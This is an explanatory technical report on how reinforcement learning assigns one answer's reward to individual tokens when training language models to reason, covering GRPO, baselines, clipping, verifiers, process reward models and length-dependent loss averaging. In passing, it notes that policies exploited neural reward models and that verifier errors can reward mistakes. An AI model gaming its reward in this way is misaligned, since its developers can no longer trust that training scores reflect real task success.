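# Credit assignment across tokens in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning: dense rewards, answer length and reward errors

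## How a language model is trained from one score per answer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored actions more probable. AI developers use it to improve language models' performance in mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the final answer. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the right ones become more likely.

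A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, but the whole answer receives a single score. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of the single score each token should receive.

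Giving every token of an attempt the same credit is crude, but it can work well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with rewards only for a correct final answer and proper formatting. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far (the prefix), and the action is the choice of the next token. Each new token is added to the prefix, and the process repeats until the model generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. In this report, an answer is the complete output, including the chain of reasoning. Papers also call this a "response",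 "completion", "rollout" or "trajectory".

Given a prompt $x$, the model generates an answer of $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and receives a reward $R$ only when the answer is complete. The reward is zero at every position before the last and $R$ at the last, so the total reward still to come is $R$ at every position. In robotics or games, trainers usually discount more distant rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that language-model training almost never does this because the reward applies to the answer as a whole, and there is no reason to give early tokens less credit merely because they came early.

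### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J$, the average of $R$ over the answers the policy would write. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To find out how to change the parameters, one takes the gradient of $J$, written $\nabla J$, which is the direction in which small parameter changes raise $J$ fastest. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns that sum into an average over answers sampled from the policy. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. With a baseline $b$ subtracted from the reward, the result is

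$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over sampled answers. Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more probable after its prefix. The factor in front, $R - b$, is the advantage, the amount by which the answer did better than the baseline. It sets how far the parameters move, and it makes the answer's tokens more probable when it is positive and less probable when it is negative.

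Subtracting a constant baseline from the score leaves the average gradient unchanged, as a policy with a single decision shows. Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.4 when it samples A and −0.6 when it samples B. These average to zero ($0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6$), and they still do when multiplied by the baseline. The same holds for a language model, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one.

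The baseline changes how noisy the estimate is. If A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, a single sample without a baseline gives an estimate of 0.4 or 0, with a mean of 0.24 and a variance of 0.0384. With $b = 0.6$, the policy's average reward, the sample gives 0.16 or 0.36. The mean is still 0.24, but the variance falls to 0.0096, a quarter of its earlier value. This reduction matters a good deal because each training update uses only a small sample of answers.

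### GRPO and the four-answer example

Some methods obtain the baseline from a critic, a second trained model that predicts the reward from each prefix and so gives each token its own advantage. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem it samples a group of $G$ answers and takes their mean reward as the baseline. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

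$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\text{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per problem, those in *DeepSeek-R1* 16.

A group of four is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the policy writes two right answers and two wrong ones to the same problem, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the division gives exactly +1 or −1. (This is the standard deviation with divisor $G$, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, define it.)

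| Answer | Length in tokens | Verdict | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | 600 | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | 400 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1,200 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

If a fraction $p$ of the group's answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When only one of 16 answers is right, it gets +3.87 and each of the 15 wrong answers gets −0.26. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

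Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division enlarges the advantages on problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that leaving it out weakens the signal from a rare success on a hard problem, which may be the answer worth learning from. According to Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 omits the division, and Mistral's Magistral divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole minibatch instead.

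Whichever scaling a trainer picks, the last column of the table is constant within an answer. This is called uniform credit. Suppose that answer C sets up the right equation in its first 350 tokens, makes a multiplication error at token 351 and carries the error to the end. All 400 tokens get −1, including those that set up the equation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect, in which a late error penalizes the good steps along with the bad one. The reverse happens in answer B if 300 of its 600 tokens follow a wrong approach that the policy later abandons. Those 300 tokens get +1, as does every "so" and "therefore", which is the same credit given to the step that solved the problem.

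Tokens with the same advantage can change in probability by different amounts. In the two-token policy above, sampling A moved its log-odds by 0.4 times the advantage. Had A started with a probability of 0.99, the factor would have been 0.01. Tokens that the policy was already nearly certain to write therefore hardly change, and ordinary prose contains many of them. Sampling many answers also helps, because a connective that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is pushed up about as much as down, while a decisive step appears more often in right answers. Uniform credit can therefore move the policy in the right direction on average, even though any single batch rewards and penalizes many of the wrong tokens.

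### Clipping and the KL penalty

Two further devices limit how far training moves the policy. Ratio clipping comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who introduced the method known as PPO. Generating answers is slow, so a trainer would like to take several update steps on one batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and uses the objective

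$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, it contributes none once its probability falls below 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum preserves the gradient so that training can correct it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

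GRPO inherited the clipped objective, but how much clipping affects training depends on the run. If the trainer takes just one step per batch, as Singh and colleagues did in their main setup, $\rho$ equals 1 and clipping never acts. *DeepSeek-R1* split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 parts and made one update for each, so the answers in later parts came from a slightly outdated policy. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of the full R1 model, it set $\varepsilon$ to 10. A token could then become eleven times as probable before the upper limit applied, and the lower limit of −9 could never apply. DeepSeek-AI's reason was that a tight limit cuts off the gradient of many tokens and hurts performance, although a loose one risks instability.

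The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. GRPO multiplies an estimate of this divergence by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximizes. This in effect adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1)$ to each token's advantage, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If the probability of a token in answer A has doubled since training began, its advantage falls from +1 to +0.98 with the $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and to +0.9995 with the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which further weakened the constraint on the policy.

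Clipping and the KL penalty make the numbers differ a little between the tokens of one answer, but neither depends on which token helped solve the problem.

Many reasoning runs, including OLMo 3 and Magistral, now omit the KL penalty. Language-model training traditionally used the penalty to stop a policy from exploiting weaknesses in a learned reward model, so a run without it depends more on the reward being correct.

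### Verifiers, outcome reward models and process reward models

Rewards come from several sources. One is a verifier, which marks a finished answer right or wrong. For mathematics, it can be a short program that compares the final result, which the policy must put in a box, with a known solution. For code, it can be a compiler and a set of tests.

Even a simple verifier involves choices. Singh and colleagues used one that accepted the last number in an answer if the policy had boxed nothing, and their policies gradually stopped boxing answers during training. A strict verifier ended this drift without lowering accuracy.

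An outcome reward model is a trained network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. In the standard design, every token gets the same label as the whole answer, correct or incorrect, and the network is trained to predict that label at each position. It therefore produces an estimate for every token, although its training labels don't show which steps were sound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from the older preference reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and gives a single score to the whole text.

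A process reward model scores each step of an answer, and its training labels typically mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Scoring steps is one way to produce a dense reward, a signal that differs between the parts of one answer. A step score is different from a value, which is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from a given prefix. A valid line of algebra that doesn't help solve the problem deserves a good step score, but the value after it may be low. The value also rises as the policy improves, while the validity of the line doesn't change.

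*DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a trained reward model and also tried a version of GRPO that scored each step. The later *DeepSeek-R1* used only rules to score reasoning tasks, because its developers had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. They used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but limited the preference-based ones to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage.

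### What one score leaves open

Anyone who trains a model on such scores has to decide which tokens were responsible for them. In answer C, 350 correct tokens receive the same penalty as the mistake that follows them. A more precise rule would have to estimate where the mistake is, which takes extra computation and introduces errors of its own.

The trainer's treatment of answer length also affects how much each answer and token counts, even when the verdicts stay the same. The four answers contain 2,400 tokens, of which 1,600 carry −1 and 800 carry +1. Answer D accounts for half of the total. If every token counts equally, D has six times the weight of A. If the trainer first averages within each answer, a token in A has six times the weight of a token in D.

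Suppose the verifier mistakenly accepts answer C. Three of the four answers now count as right, and the 400 tokens of C, including the slip, go from −1 to +0.58. The mistake also changes the values for the answers that the verifier judged correctly. A and B drop from +1 to +0.58, and D drops from −1 to −1.73.

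## Deciding what credit a token should get

Before estimating how much credit each token deserves, a trainer has to settle what the estimate is aiming at. The usual target is the change in value that the token brings about. Let $V_t$ be the value (the expected final reward) of the prefix just before token $y_t$. The credit of the token is

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

If the policy solves the problem in 50% of continuations starting just before a token and 80% of those starting just after it, the token gets a credit of +0.3. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference as the reference quantity for token credit. After the last token, nothing is left to predict, so the final value $V_{T+1}$ is the reward $R$.

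When one adds up the credits of a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = R - V_0$$

Here $V_0$, which equals $V_1$, is the value of the prompt alone. This telescoping identity fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the tokens. The following wrong answer has six steps, each treated as one token.

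| Step | What the policy writes | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | sets up the right equation | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | copies the equation out | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | makes a multiplication slip | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | writes "so" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | states the wrong result | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The credits sum to −0.5, which is $R - V_0$ with a reward of 0 and a starting value of 0.5. The value is still 0.2 after the slip because the policy sometimes corrects such a mistake, and it falls to 0 at step 6, when that chance is gone. Uniform credit with the same baseline would give each of the six steps −0.5.

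### Why uniform credit is right on average

Over many answers that contain step 2, the step gets +0.5 credit in the 80% that end up right and −0.5 in the 20% that end up wrong. Its average credit is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = +0.3$, exactly its ideal credit.

Suppose that at step 4 the policy makes the slip a quarter of the time, and otherwise multiplies correctly and always goes on to the right result. The value before the step is then $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.8$, as in the table. The ideal credits are −0.6 for the slip and +0.2 for the correct product. Uniform credit averages −0.3 and +0.5. Both are too high by 0.3, which is the credit of step 2, before the multiplication. Like a baseline, a constant added to every alternative at a position has no average effect. Under either rule the correct product gets 0.8 more credit than the slip, and the expected push on the log-odds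 of the slip is $0.25 \times 0.75 \times (-0.8) = -0.15$.

The general argument splits $R - V_0$ into the credits of the tokens before $y_t$, the credit $A_t$ of $y_t$ itself, and the credits of the tokens after it. The earlier credits are settled when the policy chooses $y_t$, so they act as a baseline. The later ones average zero, because a value is the average of the values that can follow it, which leaves only $A_t$. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the part that belongs to other tokens "aliased credit" and treats it as noise. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, reach the same result for robot policies, where the gradient of the success probability is the expected sum, over actions, of each action's log-probability gradient times the change in success probability that follows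 it.

This makes some of the stronger criticism of GRPO look less serious. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call its uniform credit a fundamental failure of credit assignment. They are right that GRPO gets no information from a single answer about which of its tokens mattered. They also derive a bias that grows over the turns of a task with a reward at each turn. But this bias depends only on what happened before the current action, and their own proof about baselines shows that such a term doesn't change the average gradient, though it makes the action's advantage wrong and adds noise.

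GRPO departs from the exact gradient in ways that don't come from giving all tokens the same credit. The group mean it subtracts includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the average gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its proper size for a group of $G$ answers, or 3/4 with four answers and 15/16 with sixteen. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can also change the gradient, as can GRPO's treatment of answer length.

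### How much noise it adds

The price of uniform credit is variance, and for a reward of 0 or 1 one can work out its size. Given the prefix, $A_t$ averages zero. It follows that the credits of two different tokens are uncorrelated: once the earlier credit is known, the later one still averages zero, and so does their product. *TRACE* (2026) gives a short proof of what the squared credits add up to. It begins from the identity

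$$V_{t+1}^2 - V_t^2 = A_t^2 + 2 V_t A_t$$

The last term averages zero. Summed over the answer, the left side telescopes to $R^2 - V_0^2$, and $R^2$ equals $R$ when the reward is 0 or 1, so its average is $V_0$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t^2\right] = V_0 - V_0^2 = \text{Var}(R) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same theorem in *BRIAR* and call it credit conservation. The average total of squared credit per answer doesn't depend on the answer's length. For a policy that succeeds half the time, it is 0.25 whether the policy writes 100 tokens or 10,000. Single answers can exceed this average. The squared credits in the table add up to $0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.49$, because that answer's chance of success first rose and then fell.

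Uniform credit puts $(R - V_0)^2$ on each of the $T$ tokens. That quantity also averages $\text{Var}(R)$, so the expected total is $T\,\text{Var}(R)$. For a 1,000-token answer with an even chance of success, the total is 250 instead of 0.25.

Each token's contribution to gradient noise is its squared credit multiplied by the squared size of its gradient. Uniform credit then produces about $T$ times as much noise as ideal credit, so it needs about $T$ times as many answers to reach the same precision. This assumes that the gradients of different tokens are similar in size, that the trainer knows the values exactly, and that products of gradients at different positions can be ignored.

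The first assumption is false. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates a token's squared gradient by $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Averaged over the token drawn, this is $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$. With two candidate tokens, the average is 0.5 for an even choice and about 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 0.99. An answer with 100 even choices and 900 tokens of probability 0.99 would have a total of about 68, the same as 136 even choices. Nearly all the ideal credit falls on the even choices, because a token with a probability of 0.99 can raise the value by at most about 0.01 (the changes have to average zero). The penalty for uniform credit is then a factor of about 136, well below 1,000.

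The second assumption makes ideal credit look better than it would be in practice, because every practical method has to estimate the values and so adds errors. The products vanish for uniform credit when the policy succeeds exactly half the time, because the squared credit is then always 0.25 and token gradients are uncorrelated. They need not vanish for ideal credit, since the average updates at two positions can point in the same direction. The factor $T$ therefore gives only the rough scale of the problem.

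The proof in *TRACE* also applies from the middle of an answer. The squared credit still to come after a prefix with value $V_t$ averages $V_t(1 - V_t)$, which is 0.16 at a value of 0.8 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Little credit therefore remains once the outcome is practically decided, but uniform credit still gives every later token the full amount. Zhao and colleagues describe a robot that drops a hammer and spends its remaining time trying to pick it up. GRPO penalizes the recovery attempts as heavily as the drop. They prove that a trainer can stop the penalty without changing the average update or increasing its variance at any point where the remaining actions contribute nothing to the expected gradient, for instance because success has become impossible. The proof requires the cut-off rule to depend only on what has happened so far. In practice, they use a vision-language model that processes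 the complete video before choosing the cut-off, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

### Why it still trains strong reasoners

Noise with a mean of zero averages out over many answers, and each update in *DeepSeek-R1* drew on 512 of them.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is a theoretical comparison of learning from total rewards and learning from a reward at every step, using a fixed set of recorded answers. If those answers cover the relevant prefixes and tokens well enough, learning from totals is harder by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps $H$. The gap therefore can't be exponential, but it could still be large. The paper's bound on the error grows as $H^{3/2}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so if answers become ten times longer, keeping the bound the same requires a thousand times as many answers.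 This is an upper bound, and actual training may need far fewer.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a small transformer trained to find the end of a chain of linked points and rewarded only for naming the right endpoint. They proved that it learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training problems start near the end. Without those short problems, learning becomes infeasible as chains lengthen. Better token credit would not obviously help in that case, because the analysis follows the gradient of the expected reward, and ideal credit has the same expected gradient as uniform credit.

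For practical training, though, the variance argument suggests that uniform credit should do worse as answers get longer, because $T$ grows and the squared credit to distribute does not. Li, Miao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and with a method that estimates token credit by showing the policy the reference answer. They then broke down accuracy on 500 competition problems by answer length.

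| Answer length in tokens | GRPO | With estimated token credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 256 | 88.5% | 89.2% | 0.7 |
| 257–512 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 1.8 |
| 513–1,024 | 68.4% | 73.5% | 5.1 |
| over 1,024 | 52.0% | 62.8% | 10.8 |

The trend matches the prediction, but harder problems, which leave more room to improve, also tend to have longer answers. The method also falls short of ideal credit because it forces the credits in a wrong answer to be negative before a final normalization, so the good equation in step 2 would still be penalized. Without this constraint, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, evidently because the signs of the estimated credits were unreliable.

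Li, Xu and colleagues found a more severe symptom of noise when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with group-mean baselines. Performance improved for hundreds of training steps, then collapsed after the gradient suddenly surged. They replaced the group mean with a baseline that varies by position and gives more weight to answers whose gradients have been large. Training stayed stable, and groups of four answers performed as well as groups of 32. Computing this baseline doesn't require judging whether a reasoning step was sound, so part of the noise can be removed without solving credit assignment.

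Li, Miao and colleagues write that if only $k$ of $T$ tokens decide the outcome, uniform credit weakens the signal at those tokens by a factor of $k/T$. This is incorrect. When $k = 1$, the decisive token's ideal credit is $R - V_0$, and uniform credit gives it exactly that. The signal at that token is not weakened, but the other $T - 1$ tokens receive noise. The fraction $k/T$ is the share of the squared credit that goes to the decisive tokens.

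The survey by Zhang puts the total gradient variance on the order of $T \cdot \text{Var}(R)$, which agrees with the derivation above. It then concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in single-turn reasoning. However, the noise on any one action doesn't depend on $T$. The typical credit of an action does shrink, but only if many actions share the total. If the credit is spread evenly over 100 actions, each action's squared credit is a hundredth of $\text{Var}(R)$, so its credit is a tenth as large as the noise. The ratio is then 10 times worse, or 100 times worse when squared, and the squared ratio determines how many samples one needs. If a single action decides everything, its ratio is unchanged. The comparison also counts a whole chain of reasoning as one action, although the gradient acts on tokens in both settings. The survey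 reports that a software agent used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns and DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 on a competition problem, a factor of roughly six.

### Credit relative to what?

This definition of credit contains three choices, and the first is which alternative to compare the token with. $A_t$ compares it with the policy's average choice at that position, which gave the slip −0.6. Compared with the correct product alone, whose value is 1, the slip gets $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Compared with a worse slip that would leave a value of 0.1, it gets +0.1.

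Values also depend on which policy continues the answer. If a later version of the policy checks its work and repairs this slip nine times in ten, the value after it rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the same token becomes nearly harmless. Jia and colleagues show that the advantages of any policy can nevertheless serve as step rewards without changing which behavior is best. By the telescoping identity, an answer's credits sum to $R$ minus a constant for the prompt, whichever policy supplies the values, so maximizing that sum maximizes the reward. Using the values themselves as step rewards can change which behavior is best, since an answer could collect 0.8 again and again by adding tokens that keep the value there. The result for advantages requires the trainer to use the whole sum. If the trainer multiplies each token's gradient by only its own $A_t$, as in the gradient above, the values have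 to come from the current policy, or the average update will generally be wrong.

The third choice is the verifier, because a value is the verifier's expected verdict. If the verifier tends to accept the result of a particular mistake, that mistake earns positive credit even when the values are calculated exactly.

### When an estimate shows a cause

Zhang's survey treats credit as a contrast: the expected reward after one token minus the expected reward after another, with the same starting state and the same declared policy for continuing. According to its first proposition, a trainer can identify this contrast by restoring the starting state before forcing each token, letting the policy continue, and taking the difference in average reward. According to its second, matching only the text may not be enough to determine even the sign of the contrast.

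The danger is clearest for agents. Suppose a transcript doesn't show whether a file is locked or free. Overwriting the file raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 if it is free and lowers it to 0.1 if it is locked. The same action then gets a credit of +0.4 in one run and −0.4 in another, even though the transcripts are identical. A model that reasons without tools has much less hidden state, since its next-token probabilities depend on the text and its fixed parameters.

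Even there, replaying the text is not exact. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this at tokens where two candidates had similar probabilities. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved grade-school problems. The test sampled four continuations from each candidate and took the difference between the two success rates. It did this three times, first from the model's stored internal state, then from that stored state again, and finally after feeding the text back in as a new prompt. Among estimates that were nonzero in at least one pass, the sign (positive, negative or zero) differed from the first pass in 15.1% of cases when the state was restored again and in 33.8% when the text was fed back in. Rounding caused all of these differences. With computing routines whose rounding doesn't depend on how requests are batched, the three passes agreed on every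 token.

These figures reflect small samples more than hidden states. Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero estimate, and outright reversals made up 1.1% and 3.9%. The errors also showed no consistent direction, so averages over many tokens are largely reliable, but the selection of individual "critical" tokens is not. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the sets chosen by restoring the state and by feeding in the text shared only 68% of their combined members, compared with 84% for two identical restorations.

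Zhang sorts credit estimates into four tiers by the evidence behind them.

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | restoring the state, forcing each alternative and rerunning | the effect of the swap, for that policy and verifier |
| Observational-causal | comparing recorded answers that took different choices | the same effect, if no hidden factor influenced both choice and outcome and every choice occurred |
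| Model-relative counterfactual | a model's forecast of what the swap would have done | an effect according to that model |
| Predictive or proxy | a score that correlates with success | a prediction |

Estimates in any tier may be useful for training, but the survey warns against presenting a predictive score as causal credit. For example, suppose half of a policy's answers contain a mistake. After half of these mistakes, the policy writes "wait" and then succeeds 40% of the time. After the other half, it carries on without writing "wait" and succeeds 20% of the time. Answers without a mistake never contain the word and succeed 90% of the time. Overall, answers with "wait" succeed 40% of the time and answers without it 67%. A score based on that correlation would penalize the word, although writing it doubles the policy's chance of recovering from a mistake.

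The value difference $V_{t+1} - V_t$ avoids this problem because it compares continuations of the same prefix, which fixes whether the slip has already happened. The policy samples the next token at random given that prefix, so the comparison is a small randomized experiment. A learned value estimate keeps this benefit only to the extent that it distinguishes prefixes with the slip from those without it.

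## Averaging token losses when answers differ in length

A trainer does not update the policy one token at a time. It combines the terms of all the tokens in a batch into a single number, the loss, and follows the gradient of that number. The rule for combining them, loss aggregation, determines how much a token in a short answer counts compared with a token in a long one. With one outcome reward per answer and no discounting, this rule is the main way in which answer length affects the update. (Step scores can also bring length in through the reward, because a longer answer has more of them to add up.)

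### Four rules

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ times its probability ratio, with clipping. Answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and the $G$ answers to one prompt have $N$ tokens in total. Each formula below is a quantity to maximize, and the loss is its negative. A sum over $i,t$ covers every token of all $G$ answers.

The original GRPO takes the mean within each answer and then the mean across answers:

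$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{answer}} = \sum_{i,t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,T_i}$$

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, take one mean over all the tokens in the group:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} = \sum_{i,t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{N}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divide by a constant $M$ that stays the same throughout training, such as the maximum answer length. This is the second change in Dr. GRPO, the variant that also leaves out the standard deviation:

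$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{constant}} = \sum_{i,t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,M}$$

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, average the tokens of right and wrong answers separately. If $k$ answers are right, with $N_+$ tokens between them, and the wrong ones have $N_-$ tokens, the rule is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{right}}\ell_{i,t} + \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\ell_{i,t}$$

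The table applies all four to the group of four answers, with $M$ set to 2,400. It gives the weight of a single token in units of 1/4,800.

| Rule | A: 200 tokens, right | B: 600 tokens, right | C: 400 tokens, wrong | D: 1,200 tokens, wrong | Right : wrong, total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per answer (GRPO) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Mean over tokens (DAPO) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 : 2 |
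| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 : 2 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 : 1 |

With the mean per answer, all four answers have the same total weight, so a token in A counts six times as much as a token in D. The mean over tokens removes that difference but gives wrong answers two thirds of the total weight, because they are twice as long on average. Balanced Aggregation gives each side half the weight and weights all tokens on the same side equally. For rewards other than 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues replace the counts of answers with the total size of the advantages on each side.

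Within this group, the token weights under DAPO's rule and Dr. GRPO's differ only by a constant factor. This no longer holds across the batch when it includes another prompt. Suppose four answers to an easier problem total only 240 tokens. DAPO's formula gives each of those tokens a weight of 1/240, ten times the 1/2,400 of a token in the first group. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so tokens in both groups have the same weight.

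Software may also take the token mean over the whole batch, as the sample code in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) does. All tokens in a batch then count equally, as they do with a constant divisor, but the divisor changes from batch to batch. As answers grow longer over a run, the divisor grows and the gradient shrinks. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this slows late training. The effect is probably modest with AdamW, the optimizer used for *DAPO*, because AdamW rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. However, AdamW can't correct unequal weights among the answers in one update.

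### Short right answers and long wrong ones

Dividing by an answer's own length changes which answers training favors. Suppose the policy's answer will be wrong whether it stops at 400 tokens or continues to 1,200. With the mean per answer, each token gets three times the penalty if the policy stops. The update lowers the probability of whichever option the policy sampled, but the penalty for stopping is three times as large, so on average continuing becomes more likely. With a constant divisor, the penalty per token is the same for both options, and their effects cancel on average.

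Among correct answers, averaging instead favors the shorter ones. Each token in a correct 200-token answer is reinforced three times as strongly as each token in a correct 600-token answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified both effects in GRPO and argued that they partly explain why reasoning models write longer answers as training proceeds, which many researchers had taken as a sign of improving reasoning.

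To test this, they trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. But Dr. GRPO changes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

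Dividing by answer length predates GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO objective they derive doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by it is harmless.

Some other evidence for the length effect is weaker than it looks. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. Before reinforcement learning, the base model's ratio was 1.67 (1,039 and 621 characters). Reinforcement learning made both kinds of answer about eight times as long but barely changed the ratio. Liu, Chen and colleagues themselves attribute the gap to harder questions, which need longer answers and lead to more mistakes.

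In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a version of an iterative fine-tuning method trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than a version trained only on right answers. Dividing by answer length would produce this difference, but learning from mistakes could also lengthen answers for other reasons. The effect on accuracy is less clear. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong answers, and the performance trends stayed the same when it repeated the comparison with the Dr. GRPO variant.

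Yu, Zhang and colleagues objected to the mean per answer for a different reason. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, and GRPO penalized each of their tokens so lightly that these patterns persisted. The policy also learned too little from good long answers. Switching to the mean over tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but they valued the change more for steadier training and a healthier growth in length. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) still uses the mean over tokens by default, as part of DAPO.

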